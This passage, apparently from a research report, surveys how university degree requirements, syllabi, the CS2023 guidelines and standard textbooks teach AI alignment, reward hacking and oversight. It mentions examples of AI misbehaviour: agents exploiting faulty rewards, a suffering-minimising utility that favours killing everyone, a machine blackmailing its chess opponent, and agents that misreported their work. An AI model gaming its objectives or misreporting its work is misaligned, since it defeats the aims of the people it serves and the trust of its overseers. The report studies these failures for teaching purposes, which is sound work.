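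Teachers can also assess work that has no single right answer. Phan and colleagues have teams choose a failure, such as a misspecified reward, and propose ways to test for it and reduce it. Teachers grade the final project partly on the quality of the risk analysis and the choice of tests. The unsettled state of the field is a weak reason to leave out how objectives fail, though it is a good reason not to test students on forecasts of catastrophe or teach one remedy as the answer.

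### Rules and incentives instead of courses

A third objection is that, even if all of this is true, courses may not be what makes technology safe. Russell's own remarks provide much of the support for this view. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), he described early death rates on the roads as "frankly horrifying" and credited the improvement to better brakes and steering, driver training, collision warnings and traffic laws. His list includes training for drivers but not for the people who design cars.

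He has also seen a role for the market. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right", because customers would stop buying domestic robots after one or two had cooked the family cat. That incentive works when the customer can see the failure and suffers from it. With a recommender system, the company may profit from the behaviour that does the damage, as the 80,000 Hours introduction points out. Liability is meant to correct this. If a feature earns a company $10 million and does $15 million of harm to other people, the company gains by keeping it until a court makes it pay for the harm.

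Russell's 2024 talk includes a fable about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby to have the rules removed. No course would have helped, since the breeders had seen the test results. For AI, Russell proposes rules that would require developers to prove that their systems will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying themselves without permission, and computers would not run software without a proof of safety. But somebody has to be able to write those proofs, and a strict rule would give universities a strong reason to teach people how.

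Kumar concedes that one graduate may not be able to change the culture of a company with 200 programmers, but argues that if all 200 think about these issues, the company is more likely to address them than if it relies on one chief ethics officer who comes in afterwards. If each programmer independently had only a 1% chance of raising a particular problem, there would be about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) that at least one would raise it. But programmers in one company are not independent, since a deadline that keeps one quiet will probably keep most of them quiet. A manager can also ignore a problem that someone has raised.

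### Four points of dispute

People who disagree about where alignment belongs tend to assume different answers to four questions, most of which evidence can help with.

| Question | Case for the technical core | Case for teaching it with ethics | Case for leaving it out of required courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do students meet now? | Optimisation, with too little on how objectives fail | Ethics late in the course, in isolation or not at all | Enough in existing courses and electives for those who need it |
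| Does alignment have settled content? | Yes, about how failures arise | Partly, but whose interests count is a matter for discussion | Too little for a compulsory exam |
| Did teaching make older fields safer? | Yes, as part of learning to design | Yes, by giving engineers a sense of duty to the public | Mostly not; laws, liability and incentives did |
| Does teaching change what people build? | Yes, because people avoid failures they understand | Yes, because people come to see consequences as part of the job | Not much, if employers reward something else |

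The third question is hard to answer because teaching and regulation can each lead to the other. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with serious risks from AI. Russell answered that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. Even if Russell is right, those people may have learned to do this at university, from colleagues or from an accident inquiry. The history of how bridge building became safer is relevant, but a collapsed bridge is much harder to overlook than a model with a faulty objective.

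Garrett and colleagues claim more than their study can support when they write that people who see ethical thinking as an essential part of technical practice "will inevitably critically consider the technologies they are building". They studied syllabi and course descriptions, which cannot show what graduates went on to do. The argument that alignment is part of technical competence needs a little less evidence, since a university can require engineering students to learn why bridges collapse without first testing whether the lesson affects their later work. It still assumes that some graduates will use the knowledge when a deadline is close and their model's score looks good.

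## What degree requirements and syllabi contain

What students are taught now is the easiest of the four disputed questions to investigate, because universities publish their degree requirements and many teachers post their syllabi. Since 2025, researchers have reviewed large numbers of both. Nearly all of them counted ethics teaching, which can overstate or understate how much alignment is taught. For example, a class on privacy law counts as ethics but teaches no alignment. A researcher looking for ethics would probably also miss the CS224R lecture on how a robot can exploit a learned reward, which does teach alignment.

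The second error could be large. In the biggest American count, 83 of 955 AI-related syllabi had some AI ethics content. Suppose a quarter of those 83 courses (about 21) dealt with wrong objectives or oversight, and 5% of the other 872 (about 44) did so under a technical heading. A search for ethics would then miss two thirds of the 65 courses that teach some alignment. If the 5% were 1%, the search would miss only 9 of 30. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the counts are weak evidence about whether students hear of alignment in technical lectures, though they are fairly good evidence about whether students could hear of it through ethics teaching.

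### Who has to take an ethics course

Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’*, reviewed the requirements for a computer science bachelor's degree at 250 universities in 33 countries. They took 148 universities from a ranking of the world's top 200 for computer science and added 102 other American universities from the highest research class (R1). They left out universities whose requirements they could not find in English. Of the 250 universities, 33.2% required a course mainly about the ethical, legal, policy or social implications of computing. Another 5.6% let students use such a course to meet a named requirement, 14.8% offered one as an elective, and 46.4% offered none.

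*Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) found a much higher figure. In a random sample of 100 programmes drawn from all four-year public and non-profit colleges in the United States, 55% required some computing ethics.

Part of the gap comes from geography. In the worldwide study, 58 of the 145 American universities (40%) required an ethics course, compared with 25 of the 105 universities elsewhere. Among American universities alone, a gap of 15 percentage points remains, and most of it probably comes from what the researchers counted. Weichert and colleagues counted only standalone courses, so a programme that put ethics sessions into its compulsory database and security courses did not qualify. Barkhuff and Zegura also counted integrated teaching.

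The samples also differ because the random one includes small colleges that do little research. Barkhuff and Zegura found that ABET accreditation and research classification were both major factors in whether a college required ethics. If that means research universities require it more often, including small colleges should have lowered the random sample's figure, and integrated teaching would have to account for more than the 15 points. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is probably not enough to explain the gap by itself.

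Even the higher figure may have little to do with AI. *The AI Policy Module* (2025) reports that computer science students who must take an ethics course usually need only a general one on computing. The compulsory courses in the worldwide study include "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation" at Johns Hopkins and "Professional Computing Issues" at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. A teacher could explain specification failure in either course, though it seems more likely in the first.

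Higher-ranked American departments are less likely to have a computing ethics course. Among the 43 American universities in the top 200, those that required one had an average rank of 120, while those that offered none had an average rank of 65. Of the 26 in the top 100, 14 offered none. The sample is small, and the study excludes general ethics courses, such as the "Ethics & Social Responsibility" course that Singapore Management University requires. Still, if leading AI companies recruit heavily from highly ranked departments, the worldwide average may overstate how many of their engineers had to take a computing ethics course.

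Data from Europe and China are thinner. Weichert and colleagues summarise a survey by Stavrakakis and others in which 36% of 61 universities across 23 European countries taught no computer ethics. The remaining 64% is hard to compare with the American figures because it counts any ethics teaching, compulsory or not, and universities that care about ethics were probably more likely to respond. Only seven of the 250 universities in the worldwide study are in China, including Hong Kong. A 2024 comparison of AI majors at eight leading Chinese and American universities found that AI courses made up 21% to 41% of the required courses, but these percentages don't show how much of the AI teaching concerns objectives or oversight.

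Degrees in AI itself are newer. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 institutions that together produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023. They used a language model to find degree pages, but people had to check the results because about a third of the initial links were wrong. By April 2026 they had found 89 AI minors and 73 AI majors, up from 62 majors at the end of January. They could analyse the full requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors.

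Among these programs, 37.9% of the majors and 24.1% of the minors required a course on AI ethics. The figure for majors is close to the 40% of American computer science degrees that require computing ethics, but the required course in these majors is specifically about AI. Muzny and colleagues sorted courses into categories such as machine learning, robotics and responsible or ethical AI, but had no category for safety or alignment. A compulsory course on AI safety would presumably be counted under ethics or "miscellaneous AI", so readers couldn't identify it from the percentages.

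The technical requirements matter at least as much. Of the AI majors, 92% require a general AI course and 77% require machine learning, but only slightly more than a third require language processing, and fewer require reinforcement learning. Students in many AI majors can therefore graduate without taking either of the last two subjects, and the Stanford lectures that cover faulty rewards the most are from courses in those subjects.

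Master's students often have no ethics requirement. Georgia Tech says that, like other institutions, it does not require an ethics course for its computer science master's degrees. Its online master's includes an optional course called "Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society".

### How much time courses give it

Degree rules show which courses students must take, but syllabi are better evidence of what those courses teach. In *How AI Ethics is Taught*, Aljedaani and Parthasarathy (2026) analysed the 955 syllabi mentioned above, all publicly available and from top American universities. Of these, 83 (8.7%) had AI ethics content. Most were for technical courses that gave ethics one or two sessions, and the common subjects were algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and social impact.

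In a similar study, *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) collected 3,395 syllabi from India's top 100 engineering institutions and found AI ethics in 75, or 2.2%. This is about a quarter of the American share, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The American researchers started from AI-related courses, whereas the Indian sample included computing courses of all kinds, many of which have no reason to discuss AI. If a quarter of the Indian courses were about AI, and all 75 were among them, the share of AI courses covering ethics would be 8.8%, almost the same as in the American study.

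Both samples depend on what universities and teachers put online. Fewer than half of the 100 Indian institutions had curricula or detailed syllabi on their websites, and Mittal and colleagues suspect that their sample favours instructors who are comfortable sharing materials. A syllabus is also an imperfect record of a course. A lecturer may spend half an hour on a reward-hacking example that isn't in the schedule, or run out of time for the ethics session in the last week.

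In the Indian study, 60% of the 75 courses gave AI ethics a single session, 20% gave it two, and 13% gave it a week of three to five sessions. Only 7% were entirely about AI ethics. None documented an assessment specifically on the subject. Exams may have included ethics questions that the syllabi didn't mention, but the syllabi don't clearly show any course going beyond the "explained" or "practised" levels of the scale, even for ethics.

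Mittal and colleagues also come closest to counting how many courses teach safety. They found "AI safety and robustness" in 12 of the 75 courses (16%). The heading covers reliability, resistance to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail), secure behaviour and safe reinforcement learning. Some of this is alignment, but a session on how small changes to an image can fool a classifier would also count. Eight courses fall under a separate heading for concerns about generative AI, which includes "value misalignment" together with misinformation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read).

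If the two groups do not overlap, 20 of the 3,395 courses (0.6%) had content under one heading or the other. This suggests that few of these courses present alignment as an ethical issue. More courses in India may teach it as a technical topic, because the researchers looked for recognised ethics themes and could easily have missed a technical lecture on reward design.

Courses wholly about AI ethics have more room for alignment. Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, used Google to find 24 university syllabi dated 2023 to 2025 and sorted their contents into 285 coded topics. Only nine concerned the future of AI, such as artificial general intelligence or the singularity, while 127 concerned present applications and their problems. This small sample gives little support to critics who fear that speculative risks will crowd out present harms.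 It is less informative about alignment, because the coding separated present problems from future ones, and alignment problems can be either. A class on recommender systems that manipulate their users would count as covering a present problem, even if the teacher spent the whole hour on the systems' faulty objective.

It matters more whether teachers connect a harm to the way developers built the system. In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) looked for this connection in six courses. All six discussed harms such as bias and surveillance. "Human-Centered AI" and "Computational Ethics for NLP" traced the harms to choices about data, models, design or evaluation, while "Social Technology Design" concentrated on criticism of platforms and did not always trace harms to such choices. Courses with more algorithmic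 depth generally explained the harms more clearly but gave less attention to governance and how organisations use the systems.

The study is unfinished, and the researchers chose courses that dealt with social effects, so its six cases cannot show how common the connection is. They do show why a topic list is not enough to tell what a class teaches. Two syllabi may both list "bias in hiring" even if only one class learns that the model was trained to predict past managers' choices.

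Software engineers often work with models that somebody else trained, and their degrees may contain even less. *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (Kahani and Jaskolka, 2026) compared the required courses of software engineering programmes at five universities with a list of machine learning topics. Only one of the five required a course called "Artificial Intelligence". Instructors strongly supported teaching students to monitor models after release, which is a basic part of oversight, but the programmes rarely covered it.

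### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

*Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023; Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024) divides its topics into a CS Core for every graduate, a "KA Core" for students who study a particular knowledge area in depth, and many optional topics. AI gets 12 of the 270 hours in the CS Core: four for machine learning, three for applications and societal impact, two for introductory questions, two for search, and one for the representation of knowledge. Eaton and Epstein, in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, count 16 because they include four hours that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. Both figures are higher than in the 2013 guidelines, which had no AI in the part that every programme was supposed to cover completely.

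The AI part of CS2023 has no entry for alignment, reward hacking or specification failure, but a teacher could cover them under several of its other entries.

| Entry in the AI part | Who should study it | Connection to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How to deal with "underspecified or ill-posed problems" | Every graduate | Deciding what a system should do when the request leaves it open |
| Bias in data, algorithms and evaluation, and "unintended consequences" | Every graduate | Harm that nobody chose, including harm from a bad measure |
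| Shortcomings and pitfalls of generative models | Every graduate | Could include flattery, made-up answers and reward hacking |
| Human autonomy and oversight, with regulation and legal requirements | Every graduate | Names oversight, but as a social issue |
| Objective functions and how to optimise them | Students who study AI in depth | The method that can go wrong |
| Learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning | Optional | Inferring what people want from what they do |
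| Human oversight and control of robots | Optional | Oversight of machines that act in the world |

The entry on underspecified problems comes closest to specification failure, but the two are different. "Keep the room clean" is underspecified because it doesn't mention the flowerpots or how often to clean. A developer has to fill those gaps before training begins, and specification failure comes from filling them badly. A student could learn to ask the client better questions without learning to expect that the robot might empty its dust bag onto the floor.

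Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same difficulty by starting with examples of behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain them. A robot that watches its owner carry the dust bag to the bin might infer that the owner wants the dirt out of the room, which it could not learn from a reward of one point per unit of dirt collected. The method has its own problems, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but a student who learns it has to think about where objectives come from. CS2023 makes it optional, along with nearly all the detail on reinforcement learning.

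One sample learning outcome is that students can describe some "failure modes of current deep generative models" and how these could affect an application. A teacher could turn this into an exam question. An answer about chatbots that flatter their users would satisfy it, but so would one about image generators that draw hands with six fingers. Another sample outcome concerns what can go wrong when developers evaluate a model and report its performance. A teacher could use it to discuss bad metrics, or cover only the difference between training and test scores.

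Oversight gets very little time. It shares the three hours on applications and societal impact with a worked application, an overview of generative models, and five other social issues, from fairness to sustainability. If a teacher gave one hour each to the application, the generative models and the social issues, and split the last hour equally, the issue that covers human autonomy, oversight, regulation and legal requirements would get ten minutes. The real division is unlikely to be this neat, because Kumar and colleagues want such issues taught alongside the methods. The three hours are also a minimum, and their suggested machine learning course runs to 44 hours.

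A teacher could cover reward hacking under several of these entries, but could also follow the guidelines without ever having heard of it. As this report uses the terms, CS2023 requires some subjects close to alignment but not alignment itself.

The core was deliberately kept small because, as Eaton and Epstein, both members of the AI committee, explain, every topic in it has to fit into the smallest degree programmes. Larger universities and companies wanted more, and they call the result "one-size-fits-none". In October 2023, members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence commented on a near-final draft. Some said it neglected classical methods, others that it looked archaic without proper coverage of deep learning, and others that it paid too little attention to ethics. In response, the committee added hours for ethics and societal implications. Formal outside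 review was much lighter, with only two completed reviews recorded for the AI part.

Timing may also have played a part. Large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, and the committee had to add coverage of them while trying to write guidelines that would last ten years. The committee tells teachers to keep up with the field and decide for themselves what to add. By 2026, a teacher who followed that advice would have plenty of material on systems that exploit their objectives, but the guidelines don't require anyone to use it.

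It is also unclear how closely universities follow CS2023. Eaton and Epstein say that these curricula heavily influence degree requirements worldwide, but Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. Both may be right, since a department can borrow a list of topics without adopting the whole plan. Adding reward hacking to the CS Core would therefore probably get it into some courses, but wouldn't guarantee that every graduate learned about it.

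### What stops instructors

Aljedaani, Parthasarathy and Aljohani (2026), in *Who Teaches AI Ethics?*, surveyed 91 university computing instructors in the United States and found that they were strongly inclined to teach AI ethics but faced "several persistent barriers". Reluctance therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle.

Earlier surveys on computing ethics give a better idea of these barriers. Among the roughly 22 universities in the European survey that taught no ethics, 73% blamed a lack of time, 73% a shortage of available staff, and half a lack of expertise. Weichert and colleagues describe a survey by Smith, Payne and others of nearly 140 educators, mostly at American universities. They broadly supported teaching ethics, but 40% agreed that it takes students' attention away from core computing, and a substantial minority wanted to leave it to other courses or departments. The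 invitation mentioned ethics, so instructors with no interest in the subject may not have replied, and resistance could be more common than these figures suggest.

Some obstacles come from how degrees are organised. Many degrees outside the United States last three years and leave students little choice of courses, which Weichert and colleagues think partly explains why fewer departments there offer an ethics course. Georgia Tech teaches its undergraduate ethics course mainly through a large lecture because it cannot afford small sections for thousands of students. How much ethics those students learn in their other courses depends on the instructor.

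These surveys asked about ethics, so their findings may apply only partly to alignment. Lack of time would be an obstacle to teaching either subject. Lack of expertise might matter less for specification failure, because machine learning lecturers already know how optimisation works and may be more comfortable explaining a faulty reward than a theory of justice. It would also be harder to argue that a lesson distracts from core computing if it explained why a model with a high score does the wrong thing. But lecturers who trained before language models became common may know little about RLHF or oversight, and could be as unsure of themselves as colleagues teaching ethics for the first time.

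Better teaching materials might help with both. More than 90% of the Indian courses with AI ethics content listed no materials specifically on ethics. They relied mainly on standard technical textbooks, including Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, so what their students read about wrong objectives probably depends on those books.

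## What the standard textbooks say

The usual textbook for a first course in AI is Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. By the third edition, published in 2009, its website listed over 1,000 schools that had used it. Deep learning, reinforcement learning and language processing also have standard textbooks. Nearly all of these books explain that a system's score can differ from what people want, but some include this in the main argument while others put it in the last chapter, and few have an exercise on it.

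### How Russell and Norvig redefined AI

In the first edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, an ideal rational agent does whatever it expects will maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. Some outside authority chooses the measure. The warning about the cleaning agent that brings in its own dirt is in a footnote, where the authors add that "you often get what you ask for". A few pages later, a table of example agents gives an English tutoring program the goal "Maximize student's score on test". The footnote applies here too, since a program could meet that goal by drilling students on old test papers.

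The definition had hardly changed by the third edition. In the opening chapter, a rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. The uncertainty is about the world, such as whether a road is clear, not about what "best" means. Wrong objectives come up more than 1,000 pages later, in six pages on ethics and risk. According to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, three and a half of those pages deal with whether successful AI might end the human race. One risk discussed there is a badly chosen utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is.

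The example is a machine built to minimise human suffering. Suppose it loses one point for each unit of suffering, and eight billion people suffer an average of one unit a year. It then scores −8 billion a year. Better medicine might raise this to −4 billion, but a world without people scores 0, the highest score possible. The best plan under this utility function is therefore to kill everyone as soon as possible. This fully explains a specification failure, but students had to reach the second-last chapter to find it.

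In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig moved the problem to the first chapter. They argue that the standard model, which Russell had criticised in his 2019 article, is probably wrong in the long run. It suits chess, where the rules supply the objective, better than driving, where somebody has to decide how much risk a journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. A car whose only goal was safety would stay in the garage. Even in chess, a machine that can act beyond the board could improve its chances by blackmailing its opponent. If a system has the wrong objective in a laboratory, developers can reset it and try again, but they can't do that once it has done harm in the real world.

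The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook replaces the standard model with a machine that is unsure what people want, which is the idea behind assistance games. The publisher's description presents this as a change to the basic definition of AI, which no longer assumes that the agent's objective is "fixed and known".

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Under the old definition, an agent chooses the action a that maximises

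E[U | a]

where U is a known utility function and E is the average over what might happen in the world. Under the new one, U belongs to a person and the agent has only a probability distribution over what it might be, so E also averages over the possible versions of U. This doesn't change much by itself. An agent that could never learn more about U would simply maximise its average, which is another fixed objective. The change matters because the agent can now gain by watching people, asking them and letting them stop it.

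The book's example works like the earlier calculation in which a machine did better by asking first, but it covers any range of values. A robot could book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman called Harriet, but it doesn't know u, the value of the booking to her. If it goes ahead, the expected value is E[u]. If it asks first, and she switches it off whenever u is negative, the expected value is E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] because she replaces every bad outcome with zero. If the robot thinks u is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, going ahead is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18.

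Asking stops being worthwhile if the interruption lowers Harriet's utility by more than 8, which is quite possible if she is busy. Russell and Norvig also overstate the result in their introduction, where they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. A robot that thinks u lies between 10 and 50 is uncertain, but it gains nothing by asking, because booking and asking are both worth 30. To gain from asking, it has to be unsure whether the booking is a good idea at all. A designer could also give a machine some other reason to accept being switched off, such as a reward for doing so.

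The first chapter includes the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and regretted it when he touched his food. It also contains an early form of Russell's argument about bridges. The authors write that because people design AI systems, a system that took control would be "the result of a design failure".

### What the new definition left unchanged

Russell and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition still follows the standard model, because almost all AI research has followed it. According to the contents of the global edition, the section on risks and benefits in the first chapter takes about three pages, "Unknown Preferences" takes four, and the section on learning a reward from someone's behaviour takes three. That is about 10 pages out of more than 1,000, although the new approach also appears in a discussion of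 assistance games and in the robotics chapter. The section on ethics grew more, from 6 pages to 19, and "Safety" is now in the title of its chapter.

A student who reads the first chapter and then spends ten weeks on search, planning and probability will therefore learn that the standard model is inadequate but practise little besides that model. The authors could hardly have avoided this in 2020, when they had only "some early results" of the new kind to teach. The definition also covers the objective people put into a machine, but not how to make sure that a trained system has learned that objective, which was the problem with the agent that ignored the coin.

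The exercises have changed even less. AIMA Exercises, the online exercise site for Russell and Norvig, still has the chapter list of the third edition. The exercises for *Intelligent Agents* include many vacuum-cleaner tasks. In some, students deduct a point for each movement or let small children make the floor dirty again. All of these tasks take the performance measure as given, and none has students consider whether an agent could score well and leave the floor dirty. The twelve questions for *Philosophical Foundations* cover threats from AI, but not the difficulty of specifying an objective.

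One old exercise in AIMA Exercises' *Making Simple Decisions* comes close to a lesson about proxies, but the chapter has nothing about unknown preferences or switching off a robot either. In the exercise, Chris looks at four used cars and Pat looks at ten, and each buys the one with the highest expected utility. Students have to say who probably gets the better car and who is more likely to be disappointed. The answer to both is Pat, who is in the same position as the developer who kept the best-scoring of 1,000 models. A student could learn this from the exercise, though it doesn't mention AI systems.

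### Reward design in Sutton and Barto

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, bring up the problem in the third of seventeen chapters because they need it to explain what a reward is. They tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not their own ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning. If it also earned points for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Van Roy's agent failed in the same way when it stayed on the stepping stone because the designer had put a small reward there.

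One exercise in that chapter is about a faulty reward. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and trains it to maximise the total reward in each run. The robot shows no improvement. Students have to explain why and say whether the designer has communicated the goal properly. The answer is that the robot earns 1 point whether it escapes after 20 steps or 20,000, so escaping faster doesn't increase its reward. The designer could fix this by subtracting a point for every step, or by discounting later rewards, multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. With discounting, escaping on step 20 is worth about 0.83, and on step 200 about 0.14.

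The failure is mild because the robot wastes time but does no damage. Still, the student has to notice that the score differs from what the designer wanted and then change the score. Bowdoin's vacuum-cleaner assignment left this out.

Sutton and Barto return to the subject in the last chapter, in a section on designing reward signals. They describe the usual method as trial and error, in which the designer tries a reward, sees that the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing, and adjusts it. They warn that adding smaller rewards for subgoals, the obvious remedy when rewards are too rare to learn from, can make the agent behave in ways the designer didn't intend. They suggest giving the agent a good initial guess about which states are valuable, which helps it at the start without changing what counts as success. They also discuss inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour and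 having a program search for a good one.

The final section, on the future of AI, discusses the danger that an agent will find unexpected ways to obtain reward, and the authors recommend care before letting such an agent learn in the real world. They treat the safety of deployed systems as an engineering problem, much as Russell does. They pay less attention to oversight. The book predates the widespread use of RLHF in chatbots, so its readers mostly learn about rewards written by a programmer rather than rewards learned from people who may be mistaken.

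### Four books on deep learning and machine learning

Most machine learning courses focus on prediction, where a wrong objective usually appears as a badly chosen metric. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) give an example in the practical methodology chapter of *Deep Learning*. If one person in a million has a disease, a program that tells everybody they are healthy is 99.9999% accurate. They recommend other measures, such as the share of real cases the program finds, and explain that training usually minimises a convenient stand-in for the measure people care about. In their main examples, the developer knows what to measure once someone points out the mistake. They don't discuss a system that finds a loophole nobody had thought of.

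The same chapter teaches a little about oversight. A system that reads house numbers from photographs can pass a photograph to a person when its confidence is low. The developers wanted the system to handle at least 95% of the photographs itself, with 98% accuracy on those. Out of 100,000 photographs, people would then have to read up to 5,000, and the system could still misread up to 1,900 of the other 95,000. This works because a person can easily read a house number. The chapters have no exercises.

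*Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024) also covers decision theory. It explains that missing a cancer does more harm than a false alarm, so a diagnostic system should minimise expected loss rather than the number of errors, and can pass doubtful cases to a person. The exercises on this take the losses as given. The chapter on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, briefly mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). None of the book's twenty chapters is on reinforcement learning, ethics or safety.

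Murphy (2022), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction*, is more direct. In a short passage of caveats at the end of the first chapter, he explains that it can be hard to design a loss function that captures all of people's preferences. He names reward hacking and the alignment problem, and mentions Russell's proposal that machines should infer what people want from their behaviour. He adds that past behaviour may be a poor guide, because people may not want a machine to copy it. This is a good summary, and the book then moves on to probability. The second volume, published in 2023, has chapters on reinforcement learning and interpretability.

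*Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023) covers alignment at greater length, but in the last of its 21 chapters, "Deep learning and ethics", which the philosopher Travis LaCroix co-wrote. The chapter opens with a section on value alignment, which covers loopholes in the loss function and failures of inner alignment, as well as bias, transparency and explanations of a model's decisions. Later sections cover surveillance, military use, fraud, copyright, jobs and the concentration of power.

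Prince's book also includes discussion problems. In one, students identify what is left unspecified when the task is defined as aligning AI with "the values of humanity". In another, they consider how Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, might apply to loss functions. These problems test understanding better than a question about whether AI is dangerous would. But students could answer both well without finding a loophole in a system they had trained, and the chapters on training come long before the warning.

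### The current draft of Jurafsky and Martin

The standard textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), changes faster than the others because it is a free online draft. Jurafsky and Martin released the latest version on 19 August 2026, and used Claude Opus 5 to suggest new exercises and look for mistakes in the first eight chapters. Chapter 8, in the first volume, covers post-training and directly follows the chapter on how language models work. The interpretability chapter is about half finished, and they haven't yet written the chapter on agents, the systems that have misreported their work and submitted forms on real websites.

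*Post-training*, the draft of the post-training chapter from a year earlier, begins with examples of models failing. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replies with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Models may also give dangerously wrong medical answers or abuse their users. Like Yang's lecture, the chapter traces such failures partly to the objective of predicting words, which the authors call "misaligned" with what people need. Students can't easily skip this mismatch, because it comes at the start of a technical chapter.

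The draft of *Post-training* may make post-training look like a more complete remedy than it is. It distinguishes base models from aligned ones, as many courses do, and reports that mixing 500 examples of safe answers into a large training set substantially reduced a model's harmfulness. It also explains that people can judge answers without knowing how to produce them, since they "simply have to have an opinion about the end result". This makes the data cheap to collect, but it also means that oversight can fail. In one of the chapter's examples, a person prefers the answer that garlic can help with colds but "may make you stink" to one that praises garlic as a natural antibiotic. The preference doesn't show whether anyone checked that garlic helps with colds.

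### Books about safety and post-training

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) has a chapter on the safety of single AI systems, which covers monitoring, control and proxies that systems learn to exploit. Other chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action and governance. Readers learn how an objective goes wrong and why a factory or an aircraft needs several independent safeguards. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has used the book for an online course.

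The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, follows researchers' definitions of alignment more closely. It has separate chapters on specification, goal misgeneralisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. Its authors developed it alongside teaching at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Both books are for readers who have already decided to study safety, so they are unlikely to reach someone who takes only the standard machine learning courses.

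Lambert's book on RLHF could reach more of those people, because its readers come to learn a technique. It covers the steps of post-training in order, from instruction tuning and reward models to reinforcement learning, and includes a chapter on over-optimisation. Lambert has built a course around the book and also teaches the material at short events, such as *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, given in Quito in March 2026.

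### How far the books go, and which pages students read

By itself, a book can reach "practised" at most. It can explain a failure and set exercises on it, but it cannot make the exercises count towards students' marks or make a course compulsory.

| Book | Where the subject appears | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, third edition | Utility functions, in the second-last chapter | Explained |
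| Russell and Norvig, fourth edition | The first chapter and the definition of AI; short technical sections; a late chapter on ethics and safety | Explained, in depth |
| Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville | Choice of metrics; passing unclear cases to people | Explained, for metrics |
| Bishop and Bishop | Costs of errors; RLHF briefly | Mentioned |
| Murphy | Caveats in the first chapter | Mentioned |
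| Prince | The last chapter, with discussion problems | Practised, by discussion |
| Sutton and Barto | An early chapter, with an exercise; sections of the last chapter | Practised |
| Jurafsky and Martin | The post-training chapter | Explained |
| Hendrycks | Most of the book | Explained, in depth |
| AI Safety Atlas | The whole book | Explained, in depth |
| Lambert | Post-training methods and a chapter on over-optimisation | Explained, in depth |

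These grades apply to a student who reads the relevant pages, but teachers rarely assign a whole textbook. UT Austin's *Assignments*, from an AI course in early 2021, required the first chapter only through section 1.1 and recommended skimming the rest. The textbook appears to be Russell and Norvig's. In the fourth edition, section 1.1 includes the criticism of the standard model, so students would have had to read about value alignment but could have skipped the King Midas story. With the third edition, the same assignment would have covered neither.

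How a course uses the late chapters depends more on the teacher. A 2021 course in Taiwan reached the material on philosophy and ethics in Russell and Norvig in week 16, immediately before two weeks of project reports. Another set of course materials pairs the book's first chapter with its chapter on ethics and safety in the opening module. Any teacher using the book could easily do the same.

UNC Charlotte covers post-training in a lecture, but the slides, *llm post training*, list Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on the subject as supplementary material. Jurafsky and Martin provide downloadable slides for each of the first seven chapters of their August 2026 draft, but none for chapter 8.

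## University courses devoted to AI safety

Some universities offer a whole course on AI safety for students who want more than a late textbook chapter or a single lecture. Most of these courses are small and aimed at graduate students. Several have students reproduce failures in real models, which required courses rarely do.

### Inside the Harvard course

Harvard first taught CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety and alignment, in autumn 2025, and offered it again in 2026. The instructor, Boaz Barak, is a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI. He required students to be comfortable with proofs and probability, know the basics of machine learning and be able to train a simple neural network (Barak, 2025, *AI Safety*).

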